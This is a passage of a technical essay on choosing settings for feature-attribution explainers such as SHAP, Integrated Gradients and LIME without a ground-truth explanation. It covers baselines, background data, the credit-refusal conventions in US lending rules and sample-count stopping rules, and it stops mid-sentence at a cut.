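# Choosing explainer settings when no ground-truth explanation exists

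## What the settings decide, and why there is no correct answer to tune toward

Feature attribution is a way to explain a single decision by a machine-learning model. An explainer is a program that takes the trained model and one input, and gives each feature of that input a signed number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. If a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 70% risk of default, an explainer might return +0.25 for a short employment history and −0.10 for savings, meaning that the employment history raised the predicted risk and the savings lowered it.

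An explainer needs a point of comparison to compute whether a feature moved a prediction up or down, and the user supplies one through the settings. A setting is any choice the user makes when running the explainer, including the random seed, and a configuration is a set of values for all the settings. Different configurations can rank different features highest for the same model and the same applicant. The user wants the configuration that yields the correct attributions, but usually has no ground-truth explanation, meaning an independently known correct attribution, to compare the output with.

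Some explainer settings determine what the attributions measure, while others only control how precisely the program computes them. A user can check the precision settings by using more computation, but has to justify the choice of what to measure by what the explanation is for.

### How three explainers arrive at their numbers

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The attribution of feature $i$ is

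$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is a subset that counts as present (a coalition), and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the values of the explained input and the rest take values from other inputs. The formula amounts to switching the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output at the moment feature $i$ comes on.

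Those "other inputs", which enter through $v$, are the background data or, if there is only one, the baseline. The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20 features, so the program normally evaluates a random selection of them. The sample count sets the size of that selection, and the seed determines which coalitions are in it. How to define $v$ is a less visible choice. Lundberg and Lee defined it as a conditional expectation, the average output among inputs that share the present features' values, and then simplified the computation by assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

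Integrated Gradients needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it for an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The program averages the slope of the output with respect to feature $i$ along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in feature $i$ between the two. The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property the paper calls completeness. The user chooses the baseline and, because the program approximates the integral with a finite sum, the number of steps.

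LIME takes a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed making many altered copies of the input, collecting the model's prediction for each, and fitting a small linear model to those predictions, with more weight on the copies closest to the original:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

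Here $z$ is an altered copy of the input, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the input remain in the copy, $D$ is a distance, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that limits the number of features in the explanation. The coefficients of the fitted model $g$ are the attributions. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The weight is 0.37 at distance $\sigma$ and below 0.02 at $2\sigma$. The user also chooses the distance, the way of altering the input, the limit on features, the number of copies and the seed.

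### Tuning without labels

A team can choose settings for a predictor by training it several ways and keeping the version that best predicts the known labels of held-out examples. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, searched for training settings for two networks that detect damage in photographs of barley grains, and reached test accuracies of 96.23% for a fungal infection and 95.78% for missing husk. They could not choose settings for explaining the networks in the same way. LIME gave different heatmaps of one grain when they cut the image into segments differently, and they had no labels to show which heatmap was right. They concluded that explanations cannot be tuned automatically, since no single measure captures how good an explanation is overall.

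Researchers have tried to create the missing ground-truth explanations, most often by using synthetic data built so that the answer is known. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on image heatmaps, places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The scenes carry no information about the class, so the paper treats the shape's area as the ground truth. But it describes ground truth in real-world datasets as "fundamentally ill-defined".

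A planted feature is a fact about the data, but an attribution is supposed to describe the model, which may rely on something else even in a controlled experiment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated backgrounds and added a small coloured square to one corner, which matched the clothing's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. The task was to name the clothing, and the reference explanation was the clothing's outline. At all three levels, their convolutional network did better on images that contained only the square than on images that contained only the clothing. An explainer that accurately described this network's behaviour would highlight the square, and would score lower against the reference for doing so.

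One remedy is to build the model by hand as well. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for explainers, pairs each synthetic tabular dataset with a handcrafted model of perfect accuracy, because an imperfectly trained model may not use the planted features. This is a sound way to test whether an explainer's code works, but it doesn't help much in choosing a baseline for a bank's own network, which nobody wrote by hand. The limitation also applies to models trained on synthetic tasks. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which tests a new attribution method for tabular data, cautions that its synthetic tasks are deliberately structured and that results on complex real data may differ.

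Human annotation has a similar weakness and others of its own. Tětková and colleagues had one annotator mark the parts of each grain that indicated a defect, and kept only the images where the answer was obvious to that annotator, 173 for the infection and 145 for the husk. The other images raised questions with no good answer, such as whether to mark the whole kernel, since grain experts often judge it as a whole, or whether to mark the bare area or its border when a third of the husk is missing. Even a perfect annotation would record what a person looks at, which may not be what the classifier uses. *ShapBPT* (2026), another paper on image explanations, acknowledges that a classifier may rely on partial details or weak correlations. In one experiment, it avoids this problem by replacing the classifier with an artificial function that outputs the share of annotated pixels left visible. This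 makes the annotation correct by construction, but only for a function whose behavior was already known.

Agreement with expert opinion is the riskiest standard to tune toward. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An analyst who had adjusted LIME until it highlighted the words an expert expected would have removed the one useful finding. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that an explanation that makes sense to people need not be true to how the model works.

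### A fully known model with two correct explanations

All of this might suggest that the only obstacle is opacity, and that a user who could see inside the model would know the right attributions. A very small example shows otherwise. Take the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2$$

and explain its output at the input (1, 1), where $f = 1$. The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the slope with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$.

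With the baseline (0, 0), the straight line to the input runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both slopes equal $\alpha$ along this line, so each averages 1/2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Each feature changes by 1, so Integrated Gradients returns (1/2, 1/2).

With the baseline (1, 0), the line runs through the points $(1, \alpha)$. The first feature does not change along this line, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that the factor $x_i - x_i'$ always gives such a feature an attribution of zero. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is 1 throughout, so the attributions are (0, 1).

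Neither answer is wrong, since the output is zero at both baselines and both sets of attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. SHAP with the same single baselines returns the same two pairs of numbers. From (0, 0), both features must rise before the output changes, so they share the credit. From (1, 0), the first feature is already at 1, so only the second makes a difference. The formula $x_1 \cdot x_2$ doesn't determine which baseline to use, because that depends on the comparison a person wants to make. Someone asking "why 1 rather than the output for an empty input?" should use the first baseline, and someone comparing this case with a neighbour who differs only in $x_2$ should use the second.

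The same thing happens with a linear model, which many would call self-explanatory. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) object to benchmarks that take a linear model's coefficients as the ground truth for every input, arguing that one fixed answer cannot be the right local explanation for every case. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP formula for a linear model with independent features illustrates the objection. It gives feature $j$ an attribution of $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the coefficient times the feature's difference from its background average. For an applicant with exactly average income, SHAP therefore assigns income an attribution of zero, however large the coefficient.

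Lundberg and Lee also proved that, for a given rule for representing absent features, only one additive attribution satisfies three properties they considered desirable. The user still has to choose that rule, so the theorem does not prove that SHAP's output is the correct one, although readers sometimes take it that way. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly describes Shapley values as "a family of definitions induced by the choice of background distribution". Sarpong and Commey make the broader point that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

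Choosing the explainer therefore also defines the question being asked. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Sundararajan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value, while the Shapley method splits it equally between the two inputs. They call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

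### Settings that define the question and settings that control precision

The example suggests sorting settings by whether they change the explainer's target quantity, which is the number it would return with unlimited computation. A setting that changes this quantity is part of the question, while one that only changes how close a finite computation comes to it is a matter of precision.

The number of steps in Integrated Gradients is a precision setting. With baseline (0, 0) and the summation formula that Sundararajan and colleagues give, 10 steps produce (0.55, 0.55) for the product function, 20 steps produce (0.525, 0.525) and 100 steps produce (0.505, 0.505). The user can see the error without knowing the answer, because the attributions should add up to 1 and with 10 steps they add up to 1.1. Adding steps brings the result as close to (1/2, 1/2) as the user wants, but no number of steps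 will produce (0, 1).

LIME's kernel width is easy to mistake for a precision setting, since it appears to be about where to take measurements. Suppose LIME switches features off by setting them to zero. The product function then has only four possible altered copies, (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the program can use each of them once, with no random sampling. With ordinary straight-line distance, an intercept and no penalty, the fitted coefficient of each feature is

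$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

which is 0.98 at a width of 0.5, 0.73 at a width of 1 and 0.56 at a width of 2. Each of these is exact. A narrow kernel describes what happens when one feature drops out while the other stays, and in that case the whole output disappears. A wide kernel averages in the cases where the other feature has already gone and dropping one more changes nothing. The width sets the neighbourhood that the explanation describes, and a no-free-lunch theorem rules out any explainer that is the most faithful in every neighbourhood at once.

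| Explainer | Settings that define the target quantity | Settings that control precision |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Background population or single baseline; conditional or independent treatment of absent features | Number of coalitions; random seed |
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline | Number of integration steps |
| LIME | Kernel width; distance; way of altering the input; image segments; limit on features | Number of altered copies; random seed |

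SHAP's background dataset falls in both columns. Users usually pass a small random sample of their data rather than all of it, because every extra row adds model evaluations. *RelShap* (2026) separates the choice of background rows from the choice of coalitions and notes that practitioners typically make both by sampling. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) adds that a finite background dataset defines its own distribution, so changing the rows changes the distribution SHAP is approximating.

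For the product function, suppose half the background population is (0, 0) and half is (1, 0). SHAP's target is then the average of the two earlier answers, (1/4, 3/4). If we draw two rows at random, a quarter of the time both are (0, 0) and SHAP returns (1/2, 1/2), and a quarter of the time both are (1, 0) and it returns (0, 1). Otherwise it returns the population's answer. Raising the number of coalitions would not reveal any problem, because the program already evaluates all of them. Each result is exact for the rows drawn but may be far from the population's answer. With 250 rows, the first feature's attribution would typically differ from 1/4 by about 0.016.

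Whether that deviation counts as error depends on what the user meant the rows to represent. If the rows stand in for a population, the number of rows affects precision, and the user should draw more rows, or different ones, until the attributions stabilize. If the rows are themselves the comparison group, such as the twelve applicants the bank approved that week, there is no sampling error, but the user should justify comparing with those twelve. When users don't state the population, readers can't tell which case applies, and this is one source of the disagreement between reruns of SHAP.

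### How people choose settings now

Researchers often report their settings without justifying them, or give a reason that does not separate the choice of question from the choice of precision. Dembinsky and colleagues are more open about this than most. They chose their explainer settings "by manual inspection of representative examples rather than by optimizing any evaluation metric": 64 steps and a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients, 256 altered copies for LIME, and 512 coalitions for SHAP, with 32 requested image segments for the last two. Not optimising a metric had an advantage, because they later scored the explanations, and tuning the settings on those scores would have inflated the results. But inspection by eye is biased towards heatmaps that look sensible, and the paper's central finding is that sensible-looking explanations need not track what the model uses.

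Their zero baseline stood for an image of average pixels, because the network received normalised images. For Sundararajan and colleagues, an all-zero baseline in an image network meant a black picture. Two analysts could therefore both report a "zero baseline" while comparing their images with different reference images.

Settings are also commonly taken from precedent. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of unwanted signal in a Hubble Space Telescope camera, used 250 randomly chosen observations as SHAP's background data and cited the software's documentation, which gives 100 to 1000 as generally adequate. That range is reasonable guidance on precision, but it doesn't help an astronomer decide whether to draw the observations from all 23 years or from one observing season. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering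 Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) compared its new method with Integrated Gradients, run from the data origin in 10 steps, and with an occlusion method that replaced features with the data mean. Sundararajan and colleagues had found 20 to 300 steps sufficient for Integrated Gradients. Unless the data are centred on zero, the two comparison methods used different reference points.

Borrowed settings can fail on new material, as Tětková and colleagues found when they applied published settings to images unlike those in the original papers. Weak checking makes such failures harder to notice. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers proposing new explainers, in which one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evaluation. Using a default or a precedent at least means that the user did not pick the setting for the answer it gave, but it is very weak evidence that the setting suits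 the question.

### What can stand in for a ground truth

Without a ground-truth explanation, analysts can justify question-defining settings mainly by stating the explanation's purpose. If a rejected applicant asks why others succeeded, the analyst has a reason to use approved applicants as background data, and a critic can examine that reason without knowing the attributions. For precision settings, analysts can check convergence by increasing the sample count or number of steps until the attributions stop changing by an amount that matters. This requires no outside answer because the target quantity is already fixed.

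Quality scores rate an explanation by some measurable property, such as fidelity, which is how closely it matches the model's behaviour under a stated test. A typical test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how fast the model's output falls. Such scores make automatic search possible again, and *o-MEGA* (2025) searches over explainers and their settings, including baseline values, using measures of fidelity and of agreement with human judgement. The search finds the configuration that scores best on the chosen measures, which does not make it correct. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not devise an empirical test that separated artefacts of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. The tests also have their own settings. Rawal and colleagues argue that choosing the neighbourhood width in one such measure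 would require knowing beforehand which explanation to expect.

An analyst can also keep several reasonable configurations and check which conclusions hold under all of them. In the product example, both baselines support the conclusion that $x_2$ contributed at least as much as $x_1$, but only one supports the conclusion that $x_1$ contributed anything. The conclusions that hold throughout are less detailed than a single list of attributions, and they depend on which configurations the analyst counted as reasonable.

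Finally, the analyst can commit to the settings and the planned analysis by recording them with a date before seeing any explanation. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist covers some of the same information, but only after the analysis is done. A dated record rules out that somebody chose the baseline because of the attributions it produced, though the baseline may still be a bad one.

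## Choosing the baseline or background data

An explanation that uses a baseline answers the question "why did the model give this output for this input, rather than the output it gives for the baseline?" In explaining why a loan application was refused, for example, much can depend on the choice of baseline.

### One refusal with two leading reasons

Suppose a lender rates each applicant's income, debt and credit history and computes

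$$\text{score} = 2 \cdot \text{income} - 3 \cdot \text{debt} + \text{history}$$

An applicant with the ratings (3, 5, 4) scores 6 − 15 + 4 = −5, and the lender refuses the loan. Because the score is linear, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with independent replacement both give each feature its coefficient times the difference between its value and the reference value. The average ratings are (4, 4, 9) for all the lender's applicants and (4.5, 3, 5) for those who scored just above the cut-off.

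| Reference | Income | Debt | History | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (4, 4, 9) | −2 | −3 | −5 | −10 |
| Applicants just above the cut-off (4.5, 3, 5) | −3 | −6 | −1 | −10 |

Both references score 5, so both sets of attributions add up to the same gap of −10. Credit history makes up half of that gap against the average applicant, but only a tenth against the applicants who barely passed, because they also had weak histories and passed with less debt. Credit history is therefore the main answer if the applicant asks how they differ from applicants in general, and debt is if they ask how they differ from those who barely passed. A refusal letter with room for two reasons would list history and debt under the first reference, and debt and income under the second.

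### A procedure for choosing

An analyst can go through the following steps before running the explainer.

1. Name the reader. A refused applicant, an auditor looking for discrimination and an engineer looking for a fault need different things from an explanation of the same refusal.
2. Write the comparison that this reader needs as a full question, including the words "rather than". "Why did this applicant score −5 rather than about 5, like the applicants who barely passed?" is specific enough to act on, and "why did the lender refuse?" is not.
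3. Choose the reference that expresses the question. A comparison with one case, such as a patient's previous scan, calls for a single baseline, and a comparison with a group calls for a set of rows.
4. Check that the model could plausibly receive the reference as an input, and note the model's output for it. The attributions add up to the difference between the two outputs, so nobody can interpret their size without knowing where they start.
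5. Record the reason for the choice, together with the reference itself or the rule and period for selecting the rows.

Some researchers accept explainers that use unrealistic inputs. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) reset regions of the input to a baseline to explain neural networks that stand in for physical simulations. They argue that the altered inputs need not respect the physical problem's boundary conditions, because the explanation concerns the network and not the physics. An engineer looking for odd behaviour may want to see how the network responds to such inputs. But training shaped only its responses to inputs like those in its data, so its responses elsewhere may reveal little about how it handles ordinary cases, and an applicant asking about a real refusal has good reason to want a realistic comparison.

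### Zero, the mean and the blurred image

An all-zero baseline needs no data and is easy to reproduce. It also suits features where zero has a natural meaning, such as the number of missed payments. In the credit example, though, it would compare the applicant with somebody who has no income, no debt and no history, and few such people apply for loans. It also makes zero stand for both a real measurement and a missing one. With a black image as the baseline, for example, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even where the classifier relies on the pixel being black.

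Earlier comparisons offer little support for using zero as a general default baseline, but their results differ on what should replace it. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) surveys several of these comparisons. On a benchmark built to have known answers, Arras and colleagues got better results from average images or average colour values than from zeros. Sturmfels and colleagues compared zeros, two kinds of noise, blurred images and the image farthest from the input, and found none of them best for their task.

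With the mean as the baseline, attributions explain why the output differs from that of a typical case. However, the average of several real inputs may resemble none of them. In the product model $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$ used earlier, suppose half the population's rows are (0, 2) and half are (2, 0). The output is zero for every row, but it is 1 at the mean, (1, 1). An analyst who explains the input (1, 1) against the mean therefore gets attributions of zero for both features, even though this input's output is higher than that of any row. Using the rows themselves as baselines gives (1.5, −0.5) against (0, 2) and (−0.5, 1.5) against (2, 0), which average to (0.5, 0.5).

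The median, taken feature by feature, fails here in the same way, although a few enormous incomes don't pull it up as they do the mean. The analyst can check either one by comparing the model's output for the mean or median input with its average output over the rows. In a linear model, the two outputs are always equal for the mean. If they differ enough to matter, the analyst should use the rows.

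For images, the baseline can be a blurred copy of the input, which keeps the overall colours and layout but removes fine detail. The attributions then measure what the detail contributed, so this baseline is reasonable for checking whether a classifier relied on texture or small marks. It works badly for smooth areas, such as a clear sky, because blurring barely changes them. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the sky gets almost no attribution even if the classifier depends on it.

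### Baselines that are neutral to the model

Morasso and colleagues define a neutral baseline by the model's output, whereas people often call zeros and blurred images neutral because they look empty. In the researchers' guidelines for Integrated Gradients, the baseline should be the closest point to the explained input that lies on the decision boundary and within the range of the data. On the boundary, a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half. Choosing the closest point keeps the straight line from the baseline to the input from crossing the boundary again, which would mix gradients from another part of the model into the result. Their program finds boundary points by moving a real example towards randomly drawn examples of the opposite class, taking smaller steps as the prediction approaches one half.

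Morasso and colleagues tested the program on four synthetic datasets. Two had two features each, one had three, and one consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of them informative. In the two-feature datasets, the program found the same boundary as an exact method. The recommended baseline gave only positive attributions, whereas baselines that broke the guidelines gave both positive and negative ones. These results are good evidence that the program finds the boundary, but weaker evidence for the baseline, because they did not compare the attributions with known correct ones. They acknowledge that they tested only Integrated Gradients and only synthetic data.

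The signs are positive because of the geometry. The shortest route to a boundary meets it at a right angle, so with a linear score, each feature differs from the closest boundary point in proportion to its coefficient, and its share of the gap is proportional to that coefficient squared. The drawback is that every refused applicant whose closest boundary point lies within the data would get the same shares. In the credit example, these would be 4/14 for income, 9/14 for debt and 1/14 for history, so even an applicant with less debt than average would be told that debt was the main reason. The shares would also change if the lender recorded debt on a different scale, because the scale affects which point is closest. This baseline shows the smallest change that would tip the decision, which is useful to someone who can change all the features equally easily, but it isn't the best baseline for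 every reader.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) extends the idea of neutrality to models with many classes. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, and the program alters the input in small steps until the model's prediction approaches that reference. On six image classifiers, the method improved most clearly on one quality score and was competitive with existing methods on the others. Martino and Tschiatschek note that the reference could instead favour one chosen alternative class, or a tie between two. That option may be more useful, since someone looking at a misclassified photograph is more likely to wonder why the model predicted a wolf rather than a dog than why it had any preference among the classes.

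Neither proposal carries over directly to a model that predicts a quantity, such as a temperature. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that such models have no class boundary to serve as a neutral point. A poor baseline can distort both the size and the direction of the reported effects. They trained a network to forecast a chaotic system with three known equations, and derived reference explanations from those equations. They needed separate references for methods that let the user choose a baseline and methods that fix one internally, because the two groups measure different things. Choosing a method without a baseline setting therefore doesn't avoid the problem. For example, one such method multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, which for a linear model is the same as comparing with a baseline of zero.

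The network forecast held-out data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999, but its attributions could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were most accurate. High accuracy does not show that the baseline is suitable, and the model may not have learned the physics even when the baseline is physically sensible.

### Populations, subgroups and averages over many baselines

When the background data is the whole training population, the explanation shows why an output differs from the average output. This is a sensible default for routine monitoring, partly because the analyst does not select the rows. The analyst still needs to check who is in the data. If developers added extra borrowers who defaulted to a credit dataset to help the model learn, the average person in that dataset is riskier than the average applicant. The training data may also include customers for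 products that the lender no longer sells.

Using a subgroup as the background data, such as the applicants just above the cut-off, makes the comparison more specific. But the analyst has to define the subgroup, and "just above" could mean within five points or within twenty. A narrow subgroup may contain few rows, which makes the attributions noisier. The analyst can also choose a subgroup because of the answer it gives.

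Some automated decision systems follow written rules and have no training data. For these, *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) proposes generating background data by counterfactual search, which looks for altered inputs that produce a desired outcome, such as an approval. The generated rows need the same realism check as any other background data, because the search can reach an approval through a combination of values that no applicant has.

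Integrated Gradients takes one baseline at a time, and expected gradients extends it to a whole set by averaging:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x')\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution the program draws baselines from, usually the training data. The attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. SHAP with independent replacement already averages over its background rows in this way. Martino and Tschiatschek say the method depends less on any one baseline and is more stable in practice. They also cite work in particle physics where averaging over background events (the ordinary collisions among which physicists search for a signal) could give more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline.

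The physics case works because physicists care about the comparison with those events. Averaging over an arbitrary set of baselines leaves the choice of set arbitrary and can hide disagreement among the results. Suppose half of a population has an income rating of 1 and half has a rating of 5. For an applicant with a rating of 3, the credit score's income attribution is +4 against the poorer half and −4 against the richer half. The average is zero, so income appears to have played no part. An analyst who averages should also look at the spread of the individual attributions, and split the background if they fall into distinct groups.

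### Filling in absent features

When SHAP treats a feature as absent, it replaces the feature's value, but the background rows alone do not determine how. Independent replacement draws values from the background regardless of the features that are present, while conditional replacement draws only values consistent with those features. If income is present and high, for example, conditional replacement uses debt values from people with similar incomes, but independent replacement may use the debt of anyone in the background.

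Independent and conditional replacement can give very different attributions when the features are related. Suppose two features always have the same value, which is 0 in half the population and 1 in the other half. The model returns the first feature and ignores the second. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Independent replacement gives attributions of (0.5, 0), because changing the second feature never changes the output. Conditional replacement gives (0.25, 0.25), because knowing the second feature is enough to work out the first, and the formula credits the second feature for that information.

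Independent replacement relies on the model's responses to mismatched combinations, such as (1, 0), being meaningful even though no such case exists. It is usually the better choice for someone asking which inputs moved the output, but they should watch for impossible combinations. Conditional replacement requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other, which is hard to get with many features, and it gives credit to informative features whether or not the model uses them. It suits someone asking what can be inferred about a person from the score, such as an auditor checking whether the score carries information about a characteristic that the model doesn't use.

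Conditional replacement can also mislead even when every substitute is plausible. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) explains a language model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One conditional sample replaced "confusing" with "brief", and the model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative. Replacing "plot" with "practice" as well raised the probability to 51%. This comparison makes "plot" appear to make the review much less negative, largely because "practice" happened to push the model toward the negative class. To correct this, Lu gives more weight to replacements that carry little information about the class.

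The example shows convincingly that a substitute adds its own influence. Lu's broader claim that the usual replacements rank the words wrongly is less well supported, because the ranking Lu treats as faithful came from using a quantitative test to compare language researchers' candidate rankings, and so depends on that test. Lu also describes a third approach, generating replacements from a causal model of the features, but sets it aside because the causal structure is rarely available.

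### What happened when people used the explanations

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether these choices matter to the people who read the results. It compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differed only in how they represented absent features. Thirty-seven participants, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets and recorded 3,735 decisions. The experiment was blinded, and every version used the same estimation method and screen layout.

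No version reliably improved the accuracy of decisions over showing no explanation, but several made people more confident. The odds of a higher confidence rating rose by 58% with conditional replacement and by 49% with a mean baseline. The version that drew each absent feature separately from the data had 52% higher odds of a "clear" rating than the average version, while the zero baseline had 43% lower odds. The median decision also took about 16% longer with the zero baseline than with no explanation.

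These results are evidence against using zero by default in this kind of work, but they don't show which alternative is correct. The version that people found clearest removes all dependence between the absent features, so it is among the most likely to produce unrealistic combinations. People's confidence isn't a good guide either, since it rose without any gain in accuracy.

One of the less clear versions restricted the background to rows with particular model outputs, as an analyst would to select applicants just above a cut-off. Its odds of being rated "clear" were 32% lower than average. The blinding may partly explain this, because an explanation that compares a case with a special group is hard to follow if the group isn't named. A lender who uses such a background should state it next to the attributions.

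### A baseline settled by convention

US credit law is a rare case in which an official text names the comparison groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which says applicants should benefit from learning, for example, that the denial was due to a recent change of employment or an over-extended financial situation. That passage explains who the explanation is for and its purpose, but doesn't name a comparison group.

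The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives two possible baselines. A lender that uses a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of applicants at or slightly above the minimum passing score. The bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* still named both groups in August 2026.

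For a linear score, this is the same arithmetic as in the credit example. The applicant gets −15 points for debt and the applicants who barely passed average −9, so the table shows the difference, −6. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so a lender that explains one with SHAP can follow the convention only by analogy, by using one of the two groups as background data.

The convention narrows the choice considerably but doesn't remove it. The commentary requires no particular method, and it accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of the two. The two methods can give different main reasons, as the credit example shows. The commentary doesn't define "slightly above", and it lets the lender calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. It also says that lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted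 against the applicant, so a letter can give "debt" as a reason without saying whose debt was lower.

The commentary gives firmer guidance on how to treat absent features. The reasons must relate only to factors the system actually scored. Conditional replacement can give a large attribution to a feature the model ignores, as in the example with two identical features, so a lender that relied on it could send a reason the rule forbids.

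### Whether a purpose only moves the arbitrariness

A sceptic could object that justifying a baseline by its purpose still leaves an arbitrary choice, because several baselines can fit the same purpose. For example, a lender that wants to tell refused applicants what counted against them could compare each one with the average applicant, with applicants who barely passed, or with the closest version of their own record that would have passed. If comparing with the average applicant made credit history rather than debt look like the main reason, a lender who preferred to give that reason could choose that baseline and state the same purpose.

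A stated purpose rules out many baselines, though the sceptic is right that it rarely determines a unique one. Neither an applicant with zeros for every rating nor a training population dominated by a discontinued product serves any of the readers in this example. A stated purpose also lets more people check the choice. Few people could say whether (4.5, 3, 5) is a good baseline, but a loan officer or a consumer advocate who has never seen the model can judge whether refused applicants should be compared with people who barely passed.

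Often several baselines fit only because the purpose is vague. An applicant who asks "What counted against me?" may mean "How do I compare with other people who apply?", which calls for the average applicant as the baseline. The question can also mean "What should I work on before I apply again?", which favours people who barely passed, since their records show combinations that the lender has accepted. The closest passing version of the applicant's own record also suits this second question, and it may be better if the applicant can make the changes it implies. If two baselines still fit, the analyst can follow a convention or report the results for both. Clarifying the purpose helps only if the analyst writes it down before seeing the attributions, because afterwards it is easy to find a purpose for almost any baseline.

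## Choosing how many samples to draw

Once an analyst has fixed the question, the sample count affects only how close the explainer comes to its target quantity. The analyst can therefore justify a sample count by measuring that error, which does not require a ground-truth explanation.

Drawing more samples helps only if the estimates converge as the number of draws grows. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that they do for KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a weighted regression to randomly sampled coalitions. They also built a variant whose variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of coalitions sampled. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

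*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) contains a similar proof for LIME on images and gives a sufficient number of altered copies, up to a constant factor. That number grows with the seventh power of the number of image segments and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width, so narrowing the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. In a related bound in *GLIME* (2023), each additional feature multiplies the number by at least 16. These results establish that LIME has a target, but the bounds are far too conservative for choosing a sample count.

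The number of draws needed depends on the model. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if every coalition's value is the sum of fixed contributions from its members, KernelSHAP is exact once the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine those contributions. A model with strong interactions needs many more draws, so a default that worked for one model may be too low for another.

### From a pilot run to a stopping rule

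The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target. For an average of $n$ independent draws, it is the standard deviation of a single draw divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

1. Do a pilot run of perhaps 100 draws and record how much the individual draws vary.
2. Write down the statement the explanation has to support, such as "employment history mattered more than savings", and calculate the standard error of the quantity it depends on.
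3. Calculate how many draws would make that standard error small enough, and set a maximum in case the answer is unaffordable.
4. Run the explainer with that many draws, then repeat the run with new seeds.

Suppose a pilot run for a loan applicant estimates the attribution of employment history at 0.12 and that of savings at 0.10. Each draw picks a random coalition and records how much the output changes when the feature joins it. The draws have a standard deviation of 0.15 for both features, and the program makes them separately for each feature. After 100 draws per feature, the standard error of the difference is

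$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2}{100} + \frac{0.15^2}{100}} \approx 0.021$$

The gap between the features is only 0.02, so the analyst doesn't yet know their order. The gap reaches two standard errors when

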